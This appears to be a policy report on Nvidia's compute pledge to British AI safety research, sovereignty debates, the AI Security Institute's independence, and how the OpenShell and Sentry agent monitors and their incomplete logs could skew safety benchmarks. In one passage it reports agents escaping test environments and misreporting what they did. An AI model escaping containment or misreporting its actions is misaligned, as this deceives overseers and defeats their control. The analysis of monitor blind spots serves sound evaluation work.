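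The episode is weak evidence about the risk of relying on foreign chips. A company that runs a closed model on its own computers can cut off foreign customers centrally, but it can't cut off a chip in someone else's data centre in Bristol that way. The episode is better evidence about the US government, which was willing to inconvenience allies at short notice. Such a restriction would also directly disrupt safety research, because a team studying how closed American models behave as agents would have to stop while it lasted, however many chips the team had.

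Many of the other warnings that autumn came from people with a commercial interest. In September Mike Bracken warned that Britain risked becoming "dangerously dependent" on a few foreign companies. Bracken founded the Government Digital Service and led the team behind GOV.UK before becoming a partner at Public Digital, a consultancy that helps organisations run their own digital services. The warning suits Public Digital's business, but Bracken's argument is still a good one. Bracken said that organisations lose control "one reasonable decision at a time" and seldom in a crisis.

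*GOV.UK founder warns Britain is 'dangerously dependent' on foreign AI* (Koopman, 2026) reported the warning alongside new figures from the Office for National Statistics. In June 2026, 35 per cent of British businesses with at least ten employees used some form of AI, up from about 12 per cent in 2023. Of the businesses using AI, 45 per cent relied on free software, 43 per cent bought external or ready-made software and 12 per cent developed their own. Most firms using AI therefore get it from somebody else, as they do electricity and accounting software, but the figures don't measure how many would be unable to change supplier, which would make them dependent.

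A week after Bracken's warning, the British AI company Cosine published an open letter asking the government to commit more than £20 billion over five years to compute, data centres, energy and procurement. Koopman (2026) reported in *'Resilience or reliance'* that the signatories wanted a plan within 90 days, followed by a ten-year, cross-party strategy. They also wanted the government to back British models for defence, cyber security, science and public services, and to ensure that critical infrastructure never relied on a single AI model or stack.

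The letter's £20 billion is £4 billion a year, roughly a hundred times the yearly value of Nvidia's pledge. Cosine builds AI models and could expect to sell to a government that preferred British ones. Senior figures from BT, Kainos, Leonardo, Telefónica Tech, Sopra Steria and HPE also signed, and their companies sell the networks, computers and services such a programme would buy. HPE, which built Isambard-AI, is an American company, and its support suggests that even a very large sovereign programme would send a good deal of money to the United States.

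UKAI, a trade body for more than 270 AI businesses, appealed to John Healey, the chancellor, two days before the Budget on 28 October. Its chief executive, Tim Flagg, said Britain could become a "vassal state" of the countries that control its AI infrastructure, according to Koopman (2026), in *Tech bosses warn chancellor UK risks surrendering to foreign AI giants*. UKAI's members would be the obvious recipients of the funding it asked for, but Flagg also complained that the government had a fund, an action plan and a hardware plan with nothing to join them together. UKAI also pointed to a recent Google Cloud outage that had disrupted banks, businesses and courts. The outage is an argument for having a second supplier, since relying on a British cloud company with no backup would have caused the same trouble.

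Koopman covered Bracken, Cosine, Nvidia's pledge, the Council and UKAI for City AM within five weeks. The paper was already reporting regularly on foreign dependence when Nvidia made the pledge, which may explain why its headline on the pledge went further than the analyst it quoted.

### What the government is paying for

Onwurah had asked the government to define sovereignty. In the letter of April 2026, Narayan replied with a list of programmes: investment in computing, research on AI hardware, support for start-ups and the security work of AISI. Narayan also promised continued "access to the frontier" and close work with the United States. Sovereignty in this sense is a collection of useful British capabilities, which the government can expand without giving up any American supplier. The House of Lords Library (2026) similarly found that Britain had built sovereign capabilities in areas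 such as AI while working with other countries, without an explicit sovereignty strategy.

The government launched its main instrument, the Sovereign AI Fund, on 16 April 2026 with up to £500 million. The fund buys stakes in young British AI companies, including ones that work on compute, and lets the government act as an early customer for some of them. It therefore mainly promotes British ownership. A successful investment would strengthen a British company over several years without giving safety researchers any more chip-hours in the near term.

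HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, announced another £60 million for the fund. It also announced £120 million for AISI, £60 million for AI-assisted cyber defence, £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and money for AI chip design in Edinburgh. Koopman (2026) reported in *Budget 2026* that total funding for AI safety and British technology companies had passed £700 million by the time of the Budget. The Treasury said the package would cut dependence on other countries, and Narayan said Britain could not "rely entirely on technology built overseas".

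But the same package included the AI Biosecurity Lab and the model credits that OpenAI and Anthropic had offered the lab. If the companies provide the full £200 million, their contribution, valued at their own prices, will make up two-thirds of the lab's announced resources. Narayan's qualifier "entirely" easily allows for such offers.

The government's plans for public compute are much larger than Nvidia's pledge. It has committed £1 billion to the AI Research Resource and intends to expand it twentyfold by 2030. If it succeeds, and the donated compute still equals about a third of Isambard-AI, the donation will be less than 2 per cent of the public machines' capacity. Losing Nvidia's compute in 2031 would be far less serious if safety researchers had a fair share of the new capacity. But they would be competing for it with the rest of British science, and the government would probably have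 bought most of the chips from American companies.

A government reorganisation has made it harder to tell who is responsible for these issues. Prime Minister Andy Burnham closed DSIT in July 2026, a week after it had asked for evidence on whether Britain should hold a position on the sovereignty of its own data, according to Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #6* (2026). DSIT's work went to three departments. AISI, which had been part of DSIT, became the responsibility of a new AI Taskforce that reports to the prime minister, according to Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026). In October, the Forrester analyst Indranil Bandyopadhyay told City AM that AISI and DSIT should insist on open publication, although DSIT had already closed.

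### Nvidia's case for sovereign AI

Nvidia agrees that countries should control their own AI, and proposes that they use its chips to do so. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, made the argument in London in September 2025, when the company announced an £11 billion investment in Britain. He said that a country's data belong to its people and that the country should be able to turn them into its own "national intelligence". To do that, it needs what he calls AI factories, which are data centres full of Nvidia chips. He also hoped that Nscale, in which Nvidia was investing, would become a British "national champion", according to City AM's *Nvidia boss hails UK as “AI leader” amid fears of US reliance*.

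The case for sovereign compute is partly persuasive. A hospital that trains a model on its own patients' records in a British data centre keeps more control than one that sends those records to an American company's service. But it still depends on Nvidia for new chips. Nvidia also sells more chips as more countries build their own AI, because each needs machines that it would otherwise have shared.

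Huang returned to the subject in London on 14 October 2026, the day of the pledge, and told British companies and government agencies not to rely on "opaque" models such as those of OpenAI and Anthropic for "mission critical" work. He said they should use open models, which run without sending data to the developer. Ingham (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang warns UK against relying on 'opaque' AI models* that Huang thought opaque services "fine, frankly" for everything else.

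That summer's American restrictions support Huang's advice, because nobody can withdraw a model that a British lab has already downloaded. The advice also suits Nvidia. In September it had agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models, and OpenAI and Google were designing chips that could replace Nvidia's. Users who move from a closed service to an open model have to buy or rent chips to run it, and most of those would be Nvidia's. The large AI labs reply that open models lack the safeguards of their own products. Both arguments have some merit for research on agents, since scientists can examine an open model in much more detail, but many of the agents the public uses are closed.

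Huang advised avoiding opacity for reasons of trust, regulation, sovereignty and control. Those reasons apply equally to CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary chip software, but he did not extend the advice to it.

### American money and "managed dependence"

Sceptics argue that Britain can't afford the sovereignty its politicians describe. In RUSI's *A Big, Beautiful US Investment Boost for the UK Tech Sector?*, Pia Hüsch and Sophie Williams-Dunning examined the American investments that accompanied Donald Trump's state visit in September 2025. RUSI is a London defence and security think tank that competes with none of the investors. Microsoft had promised £22 billion, Nvidia £11 billion and Google £5 billion. Some of these sums may overlap, because Microsoft's plans involved Nvidia and Nscale, but Hüsch and Williams-Dunning put the total above £30 billion. That is about fifteen times the roughly £2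 billion the British government had committed to AI.

Hüsch said in a separate comment, *Pia Hüsch responds to UK AI infrastructure investments*, that "Without US funding, the UK cannot fulfil its own tech ambitions." Hüsch and Williams-Dunning blame this dependence on a shortage of British capital for growing companies, which leaves promising ones to foreign buyers. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for £400 million, and the American company IonQ bought Oxford Ionics in 2025. They add that Chinese money is not an alternative.

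Hüsch and Williams-Dunning welcomed the investments but wanted to know the terms. American technology companies had lobbied against British rules on online harms, and Trump had suggested tariffs on countries that tax digital services. A government that needs those companies' money might regulate them more gently. They also doubted that the interests of American chief executives would always match Britain's, and cited Elon Musk's boast that switching off the Starlink satellite service could collapse Ukraine's front line.

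The argument about capital is convincing for data centres that cost billions, but not for Nvidia's pledge, which is worth a little more than a quarter of the AI funding in the October Budget. Britain could have bought this compute if ministers had been willing to give up something else, so accepting the gift was a choice about priorities, and a reasonable one.

ai@cam's *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025), the Cambridge brief, asks whether British policy adds up to sovereignty or to "managed dependence". Its answer, drawn from meetings with academics, companies, officials and civil society, is that policy does not yet deliver sovereignty. The government pays for research and computers, the brief argues, but public services go on buying AI from large foreign companies. British start-ups then struggle to find their first big customers at home, and many sell themselves or leave. The brief also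 criticises partnerships with American companies as agreements about access, when they should require the companies to share knowledge and develop technology jointly with British partners.

The government has since moved a little in the direction the brief recommends. In August 2026 it opened a £100 million competition for British AI start-ups to improve public services (HM Treasury, *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, 2026). Cambridge has its own interests in the debate, since it hosts the Dawn supercomputer and is a partner in SOFAIR, one of the labs that will receive Nvidia's compute. But the brief predates the pledge by eleven months, so it can't have been written to defend or attack the gift.

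Participants at a July 2025 workshop listed compute as an area critical to sovereignty in which Britain is weak. They counted AI research and safety governance among the country's strengths. On that assessment, the pledge addresses a British weakness by giving compute to researchers in a field where the country is strong.

### Should safety research accept the compute?

If being located in Britain is enough to make compute sovereign, Nvidia's gift qualifies, since the company has promised to put the machines there. But an American operator could still lock researchers out of a British data centre, so meeting that definition would not guarantee access. Clifford's definition is more useful. It would treat the gift as private compute that supplements the public machines, and it suggests that the arrangement could be improved by letting a public body allocate the hours. Allocation matters more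 for safety research than who owns the chips, because whoever allocates compute decides which risks researchers can study.

For UKAI and others who want British companies to grow, the pledge's value depends largely on who operates the machines. BT or Nscale would gain a contract. If CoreWeave ran them, researchers would get used to an American cloud that was free to them, and British rivals would find it harder to win them as customers. The lost business would be small, though, because university safety groups would not otherwise have spent £38 million a year on commercial clouds.

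Supporters of British chip design have more to lose. The government has promised to buy British AI chips, but a new chip needs researchers who are willing to adapt their software to it. Safety researchers with five years of free Nvidia compute would have little reason to do so. Still, Britain has no equivalent chip on sale in quantity, and it would make no sense to postpone research on agents until it does.

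Cosine's signatories objected to relying on a single stack for critical infrastructure. University labs are some way short of being critical infrastructure, because the public would hardly notice if they lost half their compute for six months. A government tester would come much closer if ministers relied on its results before putting an AI agent into the health service. For the labs, preferring several suppliers is a reason to accept Nvidia's offer while keeping another source. Isambard-AI already uses Nvidia chips, which makes Dawn and AMD's separate pledge more important.

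The Council's question is the most practical one, and the answer is fairly clear for this gift. The government could replace the compute for about £38 million a year, and most of the researchers' code would run on other chips after a few weeks' work. If any dependence is acceptable, this should be. The biosecurity lab's credits are a harder case because a closed model has no exact substitute and its developer can change or withdraw it overnight. Ministers accepted those credits without visible hesitation, so they could hardly object to Nvidia's chips.

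Huang would naturally favour accepting the pledge, but his rule about mission-critical work implies that researchers should be able to inspect the tools they use to judge whether an agent is safe, including any that Nvidia gives them. Hüsch and Williams-Dunning's argument also supports acceptance, once Nvidia has published the terms. The Cambridge brief would also raise the question of what British researchers will be able to do by 2031 that they couldn't do before. Trained people and published methods would remain after the compute had gone, and would be worth much more than a large collection of results from chips that nobody could afford to rent any longer.

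Bracken's remark provides the best argument for refusing Nvidia's pledge. Each gift is easy to justify alone, and accepting one makes it easier to accept the next. Ten days after the pledge, the government welcomed the credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. Turning down Nvidia would have interrupted the sequence, but it would have deprived safety researchers of a great deal of compute and left Britain's dependence on American technology almost unchanged. The government would lose less by keeping a running total of what it has accepted and from whom, which the Council's proposed map of AI infrastructure could include.

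## How a supplier's tools can shape safety tests

Nvidia's tools could bias British safety tests, though its chips are the least likely to do so. The software that confines an AI agent and logs its actions is more likely to, because researchers tend to count whatever their software already records. They can avoid most of the problem with little effort by checking what the agent did instead of relying on the supplier's log.

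The Forrester analyst Indranil Bandyopadhyay did not explain in City AM's article how one vendor's tools would come to shape benchmarks, but Nvidia's technical documents make it possible to infer a mechanism.

### What OpenShell and Sentry do

Nvidia launched its Open Agent Safety Platform on 28 September 2026, sixteen days before the pledge. *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the platform's two main parts: OpenShell, a runtime, and Sentry, an optional watchdog that runs on separate hardware and can quarantine an agent within milliseconds.

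OpenShell puts each agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer with limited access to files and networks. A supervisor program outside the sandbox checks the agent's requests to the outside world against a written policy and refuses any that the policy doesn't allow. For example, if a company wants an agent to summarise customer complaints, the policy could let the agent read the complaints database but not change it, even though both kinds of request use the same connection. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, the supervisor also keeps real passwords out of the sandbox, and a "policy prover" uses formal logic to check whether a policy grants more access than its operator intended. Users can choose their own agent and model, open or closed.

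Sentry runs on BlueField-4, an Nvidia processor that handles a server's network traffic. In Nvidia's reference design, which other companies can build from, this processor sits on the only path between the agent and the AI model that directs it. NVIDIA (2026) explained a week after the pledge that Sentry can therefore inspect their communications without relying on the agent to report its own behaviour. Sentry also examines the server's memory to see which programs are running, and uses AI models to classify the agent's messages and detect when the agent has drifted from its purpose. Because Sentry runs on separate hardware, a compromised server should not be able to switch it off.

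Nvidia has a good reason for putting controls outside the agent. NVIDIA (2026) pointed to recent cases in which agents escaped test environments and some then misreported what they had done. It compared agents to web pages, which became safer once browsers stopped trusting the code in them. A safety test that relied on an agent's own account would be worthless if the agent lied, so researchers need an independent record. Some would probably choose OpenShell without encouragement. Mascellino reported that more than 100 organisations, including Anthropic and Microsoft, were working with the platform at its launch.

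### Licences and the terms of the pledge

OpenShell has an Apache 2.0 licence, according to NVIDIA (2026). This open-source licence lets anyone read, change and redistribute the code, even commercially. Nvidia has optimised OpenShell for its own Vera processors, but Wheatley (2026) noted in *Nvidia debuts enhanced safety controls to rein in rogue AI agents* that the software also works with Intel's. A lab could therefore keep using its copy of OpenShell after the donated compute ran out, on another company's machines if necessary.

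Sentry ties its users to Nvidia much more closely. It needs a BlueField-4 processor and uses DOCA, Nvidia's software for BlueField hardware. NVIDIA's *DOCA EULA*, the software's licence agreement, restricts applications built with DOCA to systems containing Nvidia networking products. It also forbids users to disclose DOCA benchmarking results without Nvidia's written permission. Nvidia can end the agreement if it decides to stop providing the software in a particular country, which is a direct example of foreign dependence.

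The ban on disclosing results would seriously hinder any independent study of how well Sentry works. But it may not apply. NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus* puts the component that examines memory under a different contract, the NVIDIA Networking Product Agreement, and Nvidia could also give researchers permission to publish. A team planning to test Sentry should settle this before it starts, because a finding that Sentry often fails would be of little use if the team couldn't publish it.

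It is also unclear whether recipients of the donated compute must use OpenShell or Sentry. Dina described the research as using both, which could be a plan or a condition, and mentioned no penalty for using something else. Nvidia had yet to agree the technical architecture, so the contracts could still require them. For now, it is fairer to say that Nvidia is encouraging their use than requiring it.

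The choice of machines may matter more than the wording. Sentry needs BlueField-4, which NVIDIA puts in every compute and storage system of Vera Rubin, its newest platform. If the cloud partners install Vera Rubin machines, researchers will have Sentry's hardware whether or not they asked for it. Nobody will be able to run Sentry if the partners provide older machines without BlueField-4. Encouragement can also be effective without a contract, since a doctoral student with a deadline in six months will usually use the tool that already works on the machine.

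### From a log to a standard

Every OpenShell sandbox produces a log. According to NVIDIA's *Sandbox Logging*, the log includes network connections, programs starting and stopping, decisions about file access, and changes to settings. The software also grades events by severity, rating an allowed connection as informational and a denied one as medium. These priorities make sense for a company's security team, who want to know whether an agent has tried to access something it shouldn't.

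A safety researcher may also want to know why the agent tried and what it told its user afterwards. An agent can record its own calls to the model and its use of tools, but OpenShell doesn't pass that record on unless the user turns on a setting, according to NVIDIA's *Observability Overview*. Sentry's memory monitor filters out activity that its policy engine classes as irrelevant. Some events may also go missing by accident. NVIDIA's *OCSF JSON Export*, a guide to extracting the detailed logs, describes their collection as "best-effort, not a guarantee of complete audit history". That is a normal and honest warning for logging software, but researchers running a benchmark need to know which events are missing.

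Once a log exists, a researcher can count every record marked "Denied" within a minute. Finding out whether an agent misled its user takes longer, because someone has to read the conversation or check the work of an AI model that has read it. At five minutes each, 10,000 conversations would take about 830 hours, or roughly five months of one person's working time. A team in a hurry will therefore be tempted to write a benchmark that covers forbidden connections far more than deception.

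One request can generate several records, so NVIDIA warns users not to count each record as a separate request. A high number of denials is ambiguous because it may come from a badly behaved agent or from a policy so strict that it blocks ordinary work.

The researchers' choice of what to count then affects which safeguards look good. Suppose one company sells software that blocks forbidden connections, while another trains its agent to ask the user before doing anything irreversible. The software leaves a record whenever it blocks a connection, but the training leaves none because the agent never makes the forbidden request. A benchmark that counted blocked requests would score the training at zero, however much harm it had prevented.

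Other researchers may adopt this benchmark simply because it is convenient. It would be free, run on machines they already had, and come with published scores for comparison. Organisations already working with Nvidia's platform would be likely users, and each developer that reported a score would make it slightly more awkward for the others not to.

Finally, a regulator or public buyer has to decide which agents are safe enough. It may not have the staff to write its own test, so it chooses the one most developers already use. A hospital, for example, might buy only agents whose safeguards stop at least 90 per cent of forbidden actions on that test. Nvidia's decisions about logging would then have helped determine which products passed, even though nobody at the company wrote or requested the rule.

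Each step is ordinary, which makes the path believable, but the hospital ends up with a bad rule only if all of them happen. The early steps are the most likely because they require only that researchers save time. Adoption by a regulator is much less certain because it would take years and give critics many chances to object.

The resulting slant might also favour a type of product more than it favoured Nvidia. The American software company Docker sells an audit log for its own agent sandbox. Docker's *Audit logging* describes the log as recording who triggered each decision, when, which rule matched, and whether the sandbox allowed the action. OpenShell records much the same kind of information. A team that moved its benchmark from OpenShell to Docker could get nearly identical scores and conclude that the benchmark was unbiased, even though the same failures were missing from both logs.

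### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose researchers test two safeguards, A and B, against the same 100 forbidden actions. The vendor's log records only 80 of them.

| | Forbidden actions | Stopped by A | Stopped by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded in the log | 80 | 76 (95%) | 70 (87.5%) |
| Missing from the log | 20 | 0 (0%) | 15 (75%) |
| All actions | 100 | 76 (76%) | 85 (85%) |

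A researcher who relies on the log will report that A leads by 95 per cent to 87.5 per cent, but on all 100 actions B leads by 85 per cent to 76 per cent. The hospital with the 90 per cent rule would accept A and reject B, although A lets through 24 forbidden actions and B only 15.

An incomplete log can still rank the safeguards correctly. A would be better if each safeguard stopped the same share of the missing actions as of the recorded ones. B comes out ahead here because it is much better at stopping the actions missing from the log. It overtakes A once it stops seven of those 20, for a total of 77.

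The log must record more than about 91 per cent of forbidden actions to put A and B in the right order. If it records a share *r* of them and each safeguard's success rates stay the same, A stops 0.95*r* of all forbidden actions and B stops 0.875*r* + 0.75(1 − *r*). These are equal when 0.825*r* = 0.75, so *r* is about 0.91. A researcher who had only the log couldn't tell whether it was that complete. Running the test a thousand times wouldn't help, because A would still score about 95 per cent.

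Researchers can avoid relying on the runtime's log by scoring the outcome directly. If they have written 100 forbidden actions into a test, they know what to look for and can check afterwards whether the agent deleted the file or sent the password. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti et al., 2024), a benchmark for agents that handle tasks such as email, banking and travel bookings, works this way. It has 97 tasks and 629 security tests. After each run, a program checks the state of the simulated email account or bank, so a gap in the log would not change the score.

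Scoring outcomes is harder when researchers study agents in real use. Nobody has a complete list of the things an agent in a busy office might do wrong, so the log may be the best evidence available. Bandyopadhyay's concern is more serious in these studies than in laboratory tests.

### Chips, runtime and funding

The chips a model runs on can change its test scores. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan and colleagues (2025) gave models the same mathematics and programming problems while varying the type of chip, the number of chips and the batch size (how many requests the chips process together). They turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' answers and used a common 16-bit number format. One reasoning model's accuracy still varied by up to 9 per cent, and the length of its answers by up to 9,000 tokens (word fragments).

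The cause is rounding, which can differ when a computer adds the same numbers in a different order. The difference is tiny but occasionally enough to make the model choose another word, which may change everything it writes afterwards. In the study, more precise 32-bit arithmetic removed most of the variation but used more memory and time.

The same thing can happen without a change of chip. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He and colleagues at the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes asking a model the same question 1,000 times with the randomness turned off and getting 80 different answers. The answers varied because the batch size, the number of requests processed together, changed with the load on the server. When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size didn't affect the result, all 1,000 answers were identical.

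These effects could easily spoil a comparison between safeguards, because a variation of nine points would be as large as B's true lead over A in the invented example. But Yuan and colleagues found this variation among Nvidia's own chips, and rounding has no obvious tendency to make Nvidia's safety products look better. Researchers can measure this noise by repeating a test under different settings, whereas repeating the test would not change the bias that an incomplete log introduces.

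Chips have a slower influence on which ideas researchers pursue. Sara Hooker (2020) argued in *The Hardware Lottery* that some research ideas succeed because they suit the available hardware and software, even when they are not the best ideas. Five more years of Nvidia chips would strengthen that tendency a little, but Isambard-AI and most of the world's AI laboratories already have the same effect.

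The runtime has a more direct influence because it affects which actions researchers can see and which controls they can test. The rounding studies provide no evidence of how large this influence is. Neither study changed what a runtime recorded or compared rankings of safeguards, and the problems they used did not involve agents breaking rules.

The best evidence on how funding affects research findings comes from medicine. Lundh and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, reviewed 75 papers that compared manufacturers' drug and device studies with studies funded in other ways. The sponsored studies were 27 per cent more likely to report that a product worked and 34 per cent more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Standard checks of study quality did not explain the difference, so a sponsored trial could apparently follow the usual rules and still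 be more likely to favour the sponsor's product.

Medicine is an imperfect comparison, because those sponsors were usually paying for tests of their own products. Most researchers with Nvidia's compute will presumably test AI agents made by somebody else, and a bad result for an agent could help Nvidia sell safeguards. The medical evidence is most relevant to a study of whether OpenShell or Sentry works, because a university using donated Nvidia compute for that study would be in much the same position as a hospital testing a drug with the manufacturer's money.

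Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) found in *A narrowing of AI research?* that AI papers involving companies covered a narrower range of topics than academic papers. Company researchers concentrated on deep learning methods that need a lot of data and compute, and gave less attention to the social and ethical implications of AI. But the study compared papers by who wrote them, so it can't show that company money changed anyone's agenda. Companies may instead hire people who already prefer deep learning.

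Nvidia has been fairly open about its agenda for agent safety. In September it responded to the debate over the pace of agent development by calling for faster safety research, and argued that security had allowed the internet to grow more quickly. A researcher could spend five years improving sandboxes without challenging that view. Someone who asked whether hospitals should use agents at all might challenge it, but would mostly need time with doctors and patients, which donated chip-hours can't provide. Any large donation of compute favours experiments over other kinds of research, even if the donor never expresses a preference.

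None of these studies directly tests the claim that one vendor's tools lead to benchmarks that reflect those tools. A direct test would give several teams the same agents and safeguards but different runtimes, ask each team to write a benchmark, and compare the resulting rankings. The existing evidence shows that hardware can change scores and that sponsorship can affect conclusions, but Bandyopadhyay's claim about tooling is still a reasonable guess about how busy researchers behave.

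### How far the replies go

One reply is that anyone can inspect OpenShell's code. A critic who suspects that the log omits an event can check the code, add the event and publish a corrected version. Nvidia also points out that the policies are written in plain text, so a reviewer can see what an agent is allowed to do without understanding the code that enforces them. This is a strong reply for OpenShell, because others can fix flaws in its logging without Nvidia's approval.

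However, open code helps only if someone reads it. Reading code is a good way to find out what a program does, but readers are unlikely to notice that it fails to record some kind of harm unless they have already thought of that harm. Open code also gives less protection with Sentry. DOCA's licence restricts reverse engineering, and even a complete copy of Sentry's code wouldn't show why one of its AI models had classified a message as suspicious. Researchers would have to test the classifier on many examples and compare its decisions with their own.

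Another reply is that researchers choose their own questions. BOLD and SOFAIR set their aims before Nvidia made its offer, which is a fairly good defence against the fear that Nvidia will dictate their research. The defence is weaker for the wider safety community, because nobody has said who will choose among the applicants. If the selectors preferred projects that used OpenShell, researchers would soon learn to propose them.

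Letting researchers choose their own questions also doesn't prevent the problem with the log. Without any interference from Nvidia, a team could decide to study whether agents obey their users, then measure obedience by counting denied requests because those are the data it has.

Neutral testing software already exists, which is the most useful reply to this concern. In May 2024 the AI Security Institute released Inspect, a free, open-source framework for testing AI models and agents. An Inspect test consists of a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that attempts them, and a "scorer" that marks the results. Researchers can change the model or the sandbox without changing the tasks or the scorer. Inspect also records the model's messages and tool calls, so a scorer can examine both what an agent told its user and where it tried to connect.

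Researchers can run Inspect on the donated chips. With some programming, a team could also run its agents inside OpenShell and score them with Inspect. This would give the team Nvidia's containment without requiring it to accept Nvidia's log as the measure of success. That would be sensible for most of the research under the pledge, and the extra cost would be small compared with $50 million of compute a year.

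But Inspect can't make a benchmark neutral by itself. Researchers still write the tasks and the scorers, and a scorer that reads only OpenShell's log would bring back all the omissions in the example with A and B. Inspect also helps little with a study of Sentry, which needs Nvidia's hardware however researchers score the results. And it can't stop a regulator from choosing a poor benchmark because it is popular. To recognise a poor benchmark, the regulator needs advice from people who understand the tests and don't depend on the companies whose products they are judging.

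## What independence means for the AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the obvious body to advise a regulator or a hospital on whether a safety test is sound. It is funded mainly by public money and writes its own testing software, so it does not need Nvidia's gift. But it is part of the government it advises, and it sees the newest American models before release only if their developers and the US government agree. Both limits predate Nvidia's pledge and affect the institute's independence far more.

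### Four kinds of independence

Whether a tester is independent depends on whom it might have to displease. A university professor can criticise ministers freely but may never see an unreleased AI model. A company's own safety team sees every model, but its members could lose their jobs for criticising one. For a body like AISI, four kinds of independence matter:

- Legal independence means that ministers can't stop a test, hold back a report or remove a director over an unwelcome result.
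- Financial independence means that nobody with an interest in the result can cut off the tester's money.
- Independent access means that the tester can examine a model without the consent of its developer or of a foreign government.
- Independent technical means are the staff, software and compute to run and interpret tests without help from the company whose product is under test.

The table shows AISI's position in autumn 2026. Frontier developers are the companies that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability.

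| Kind of independence | From whom | AISI's position |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | Ministers | Weak, because it is part of the government |
| Financial | Ministers, developers, suppliers | Dependent on ministers, largely independent of companies |
| Access to models | Frontier developers, the US government | Weak for closed models, strong for open ones |
| Technical means | Developers, chip and cloud suppliers | Strong in staff and software, reliant on foreign chips |

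### Inside the government

The AI Security Institute has been under Prime Minister Andy Burnham's AI Taskforce since DSIT closed in July, though its website still describes it as a directorate of that department. It is a division of the government with no statute of its own, so ministers can move, merge or close it without asking Parliament.

Its leaders have also worked directly for the prime minister. Until the end of September, Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She then became the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to the Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Someone in both kinds of post can take a worrying result straight to the prime minister but may find it awkward to publish one that embarrasses him.

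The institute's closeness to government can be useful, because few outside regulators could get a prime minister to read their warning aloud within a day. The institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). The next day Burnham read two passages of the letter to a parliamentary committee, and Liam Byrne published a transcript (*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). The directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, which seemed to be speeding up development. They believed, while "highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also warned that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could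 outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026), and saw no reliable evidence that those techniques would be good enough for much more capable systems.

It was not a hard test of AISI's independence, though. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency, and the letter helped him do it. The passages he read concern the risks from AI and don't mention the institute's powers, budget or access to models. A harder test would come if ministers bought an AI agent for the benefits system and AISI then found it unsafe. The institute has no statutory right to publish such a finding if ministers object.

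The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends making AISI an independent technical body. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which Byrne chairs, argues that decisions about which risks society should accept must rest with the government, which answers to Parliament. The two positions are compatible. Legal independence would protect AISI's measurement of, for example, how often an AI agent leaks patients' records, and a minister could still decide whether that was too often for the health service.

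AISI also depends on ministers for money, and a chancellor could shrink it at the next spending review without giving a reason. The government's October package included £120 million for the institute, which Bloomberg has called the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. If that money had to last three years, it would provide £40 million a year, about the stated yearly value of Nvidia's compute. The institute tells job applicants that it has "substantial funding and computing resources", without giving amounts. Companies contribute to some of the grants AISI runs, but no developer or chip maker could close the institute by withdrawing money.

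### Losing access in September 2026

AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, so it can test frontier models before release only if their developers agree. Developers benefit from the testing because they can fix flaws before launch. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), an article in Tech Policy Press, reports that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities this way.

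In September 2026 the arrangement broke down. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, and the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham about it in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. On 22 September Anthropic launched another model, Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Reports followed that AISI would not get these models either. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) called this the institute's second blow that month.

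*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relays a Politico report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models. The official's justification was "Because they're American companies". That reason would apply to any American developer and any foreign tester, so AISI did not cause the request and could not have prevented it.

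The request resembled that summer's restrictions. Constantin reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) that the White House was choosing which companies could use new American models.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. It probably lasted longer for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 model, because the company had already withheld it when Politico published its report.

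The damage to AISI's work depended on whether a model was on general sale. If it is, testers can use it as any customer does, and they lose only the chance to find its faults before the public can. Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations. AISI could not buy access to it, and Britain had no independent view of what it could do.

Open models can't disappear in this way. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking abilities of two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found them similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If every American company stopped cooperating, AISI could therefore still study models with hacking abilities about half a year behind the best. That would be enough for a lot of research on agents, but AISI could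 not warn Britain about the newest model in the week it came out.

### The powers ministers want

Ministers have long described AISI as a research body. In October 2025, a peer asked whether the government planned to give AISI binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd, answering for DSIT, spoke of its commitment to scientific research into the most serious risks, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

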